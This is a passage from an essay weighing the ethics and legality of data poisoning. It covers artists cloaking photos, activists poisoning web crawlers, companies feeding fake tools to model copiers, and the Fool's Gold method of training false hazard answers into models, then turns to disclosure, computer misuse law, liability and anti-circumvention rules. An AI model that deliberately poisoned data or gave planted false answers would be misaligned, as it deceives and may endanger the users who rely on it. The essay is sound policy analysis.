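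A weak cloak can leave its user worse off than no cloak if it leads her to post more. The artist Autumn Beverly had taken her work offline after finding it in the LAION image collection. In MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* (2023), she says that Glaze and Nightshade gave her the confidence to post again. Less than a year later, Hönig and colleagues showed that simple processing removed most of Glaze's protection.

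Her decision may still have been right, since artists need people to see their work and a cloak might stop some copying. But she could judge that only if the toolmakers told her how often the cloak fails. The same mistake is worse for someone who fears sexual fakes and gains nothing comparable from posting another portrait.

### Four cases compared

| Case | Consent | Targeting | Openness | Harm prevented |
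|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person cloaks her own photos | She alters pictures of herself | Models trained on those pictures | She can announce it, though this helps the trainer | Severe for her, but the cloak often fails |
| A group poisons web crawlers at large | Site owners agree; people who use the models don't | Anyone who trains on the pages | Public campaign, unlabelled pages | Enormous by the group's account, but speculative |
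| A company spoils the data of those who copy its model | Honest customers usually haven't agreed to altered answers | Narrow if the company can identify copiers | Usually secret | Mostly commercial, with some safety benefit |
| A developer plants false answers about hazards | Later users of tampered copies haven't agreed | Tampered copies, which may reach strangers | A notice is possible | Potentially many deaths |

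Cloaking one's own photographs is easy to defend because the pictures still serve their purpose and the cloak affects only models that learn from them. Anyone whose pictures include friends should probably ask them first, but that is ordinary courtesy when posting photographs. The main objection is that the cloak may not work.

Poisoning crawlers indiscriminately is the hardest to justify. According to Landymore, the people behind Poison Fountain think regulation alone can't deal with a technology that has already spread worldwide, and a member of the project said that "what's left is weapons". This is very different from Rawls's appeal to fellow citizens to change the law. If machine intelligence threatened everyone's life, even considerable damage might be justified, but only if it reduced the threat. A few faulty pages in an enormous dataset almost certainly don't reduce it, but they may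 worsen a small model that a hobbyist trains on them.

A company that poisons its outputs has a stronger case, because copiers break terms that they accepted. Closing their accounts would deceive nobody, but Anthropic's experience with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts suggests that this isn't always enough. The ethics of poisoning then depend on how well the company can single out copiers. A fake tool of the kind found in Claude Code's source code might never affect an honest customer's work. Giving all customers slightly worse answers harms them mainly for the company's benefit, and the company should at least tell them.

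Planting false answers about hazards could prevent the most serious harms, but it could also cause other harms. A wrong temperature or ingredient may make a dangerous procedure fail harmlessly, or it may start a fire. For Fool's Gold, an AI model wrote 1,408 false answers as training examples, and reviewers judged 8.8% of them potentially more hazardous than the originals. The falsehoods also spread beyond the intended subjects. When Russinovich tested the altered Qwen3-14B on harmful requests outside the chemical and biological domains, 41% of its answers after tampering had fatal flaws, compared with 8% for the unprotected model.

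Accidents could hurt neighbours and firefighters, who are not to blame even if the people who follow such instructions are. But a working weapon could kill far more people than a failed one, so a small added risk of accidents might be worth accepting for a few extremely dangerous procedures. That risk is much harder to accept for ordinary drugs or household chemicals, where people with no wish to hurt anyone may be the most likely to ask.

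A developer should also consider less dangerous methods before planting false answers. Leaving hazardous material out of pretraining avoids deliberately teaching anyone a wrong procedure, though a filtered model may still guess wrong. It is too late to filter the pretraining data of a finished model, but developers should consider doing so when they plan the next one.

### Disclosure

Labeling poisoned data lets both honest and malicious users avoid it. *Data Leverage* observes that if a company can detect and delete poisoned data, the poisoning amounts to a data strike, in which people withhold their data. That result suits an artist who wants companies to leave her pictures alone, so she loses nothing by labeling them. But a protector who wants to ruin a model needs the trainer to keep the poisoned data, and a label helps the trainer remove it.

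Labels also get lost, as Nottingham's point about metadata shows, and they have no agreed format. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes competing standards for EU opt-outs and a European Commission consultation on which protocols to recognise. A standard label for poisoned data would probably face the same problem, with less support from the companies that collect data.

A database's managers could also give partial notice. For example, they could announce that 100 of 1,000 records are false but give the list of false records only to users whose identity they have checked. Those users can delete the false records, while a malicious trainer has to check all 1,000 or accept the errors. But a student without the right credentials faces the same choice, and any user who has the list can leak it. As with the virus database, restricting access to the true records would be simpler.

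For some poisons, warning users helps more than it hurts. Russinovich says a defence based on deception should keep its value after people learn about it, and Fool's Gold partly does. A notice that tampered copies may give confident but false answers doesn't reveal which answers are false, but it could stop a cautious person from following one and give a malicious user a reason to distrust all of them. Russinovich says any release would need such a notice and a signal of where the model came from. Anyone who shares a tampered copy can remove the notice, though, so it might not reach the people who need it most.

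The fake tools in Claude Code are at the other extreme, because a copier who knows about them can delete them. Even in this case, a company could tell customers in its terms that it may alter some outputs to detect or deter copying, without describing how. Customers could then decide whether to accept this, and copiers would learn little they didn't already suspect.

### Computer misuse offences

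No court seems to have decided whether publishing poisoned material for others to collect is a crime. In the United States, the closest rule is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It prohibits knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation. Courts have read "protected computer" to include almost anything connected to the internet, and "damage" includes any impairment to the integrity of data or a program.

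*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concludes that poisoning probably violates this rule on its face. But its example is a user who sends bad data to a company's service, which then retrains on it. An artist who posts a cloaked picture on her own website sends nothing to an AI company until its crawler requests the page. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that answering the request counts as a transmission, and that the resulting bad model counts as damage to a computer.

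Intent also matters. Someone who cloaks a portrait can say she wanted to keep her face out of a model. Poison Fountain's founders would find it harder to claim a protective motive because they have announced that they want to inflict damage.

Another part of the same Act bans unauthorised access to computers, but it is less of a threat to poisoners, who usually don't break into anything. *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) explains that the Supreme Court's test in *Van Buren v. United States* is whether a technological gate kept the person out. The Act also lets people who suffer loss sue, but someone who makes sexual fakes is unlikely to sue over the victim's poisoned photographs.

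The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts in relation to a computer that are intended to impair a program or the reliability of data. It also covers recklessness, so it may apply to people who didn't intend any damage. It remains undecided whether posting a file on one's own website is an unauthorised act in relation to a crawler's computer.

EU member states must criminalise serious intentional interference with computer systems and data. Schoettner (2026), in *Data Poisoning as Resistance*, cites section 303a of the German criminal code, which bans unlawfully altering data, and notes that there is little information on the legality of poisoning. That section applies much more clearly to tampering with another person's dataset than to editing one's own picture. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against data poisoning where appropriate,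 but doesn't itself make poisoning an offence.

### Contracts and injuries

Terms of service often forbid customers to interfere with a company's systems, so uploading poisoned data to a fine-tuning service would probably violate those terms. But a contract binds only people who have agreed to it, so an artist who has never used a company's product usually isn't bound by its terms. A scientist who submits false records to a shared database, by contrast, may well have promised that they are accurate.

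If a company poisons its own outputs, customers who paid for correct answers and received degraded ones might claim breach of contract or a deceptive commercial practice. No court seems to have ruled on such a claim.

Bick (2024) calls poisoning a legal self-help technique. Self-help is common among owners of creative work, who mostly shame copiers in public, as Adler and Fromer (2019) found in *Taking Intellectual Property into Their Own Hands*. Unlike data poisoning, shaming does not damage a copier's model. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), a case about harmful self-help, the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages for a trespasser whom a farmhouse owner had injured with a spring-loaded shotgun. The court held that the owner was not entitled to protect an empty building with a device likely to cause serious injury.

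A false answer differs from a shotgun because the user has to choose to follow it. Even so, the case suggests that developers could be liable for a wrongdoer's injuries. An injured neighbour would have a more sympathetic claim, and the developer's own safety tests might show that the danger was foreseeable. Poisoned data spread across the web would be much harder to connect to an injury, because the claimant would have to show that it changed a particular model's answer. These questions are also untested in court.

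### Removing a cloak

US copyright law bans bypassing a technological measure that controls access to a work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that the law doesn't ban bypassing a measure that only controls copying, although what someone does afterwards may still infringe copyright. Anyone can open and view a cloaked picture, so removing the cloak probably doesn't bypass an access control.

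Two recent rulings support that reading without settling it. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a New York court rejected a claim that OpenAI had bypassed an access control by ignoring robots.txt. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a ruling that let claims proceed over a system that blocks bots but admits people, because such a system does control access. A cloak admits both bots and people, and only affects what a model learns afterwards.

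Selling or distributing a removal tool may fall under a separate ban in the same US law, which covers tools made primarily to get around measures that protect a copyright owner's rights, including the right to control copying. The Reddit court dismissed a claim under this ban because blocking bots doesn't control what people do with the content once they have it. A cloak comes closer to qualifying as such a measure because it is meant to limit later use. But it doesn't stop anyone from copying the file, and if training is fair use, the owner may have no right to prevent that use. No court seems to have decided whether a cloak qualifies.

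European law may protect cloaks better. The EU's 2001 copyright directive covers copy controls as well as access controls, and its definition of a protective measure includes encryption, scrambling or "other transformation of the work". A cloak is arguably such a transformation. But the measure must also achieve its protective purpose, and a trainer could cite the tests in which ordinary image processing defeated the cloak. The directive's ban on circumvention applies only to people who know, or have good reason to know, that they are circumventing a protection. A label would help to prove that they knew, so artists have one more reason to announce their cloaks. European courts don't seem to have ruled on this either.

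A broad ban might do little to deter the people victims fear most, because anonymous makers of sexual fakes already risk more serious charges. It would pose a greater risk to researchers who test cloaks and publish under their own names. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that good-faith AI research in the United States still has no clear legal safe harbour.
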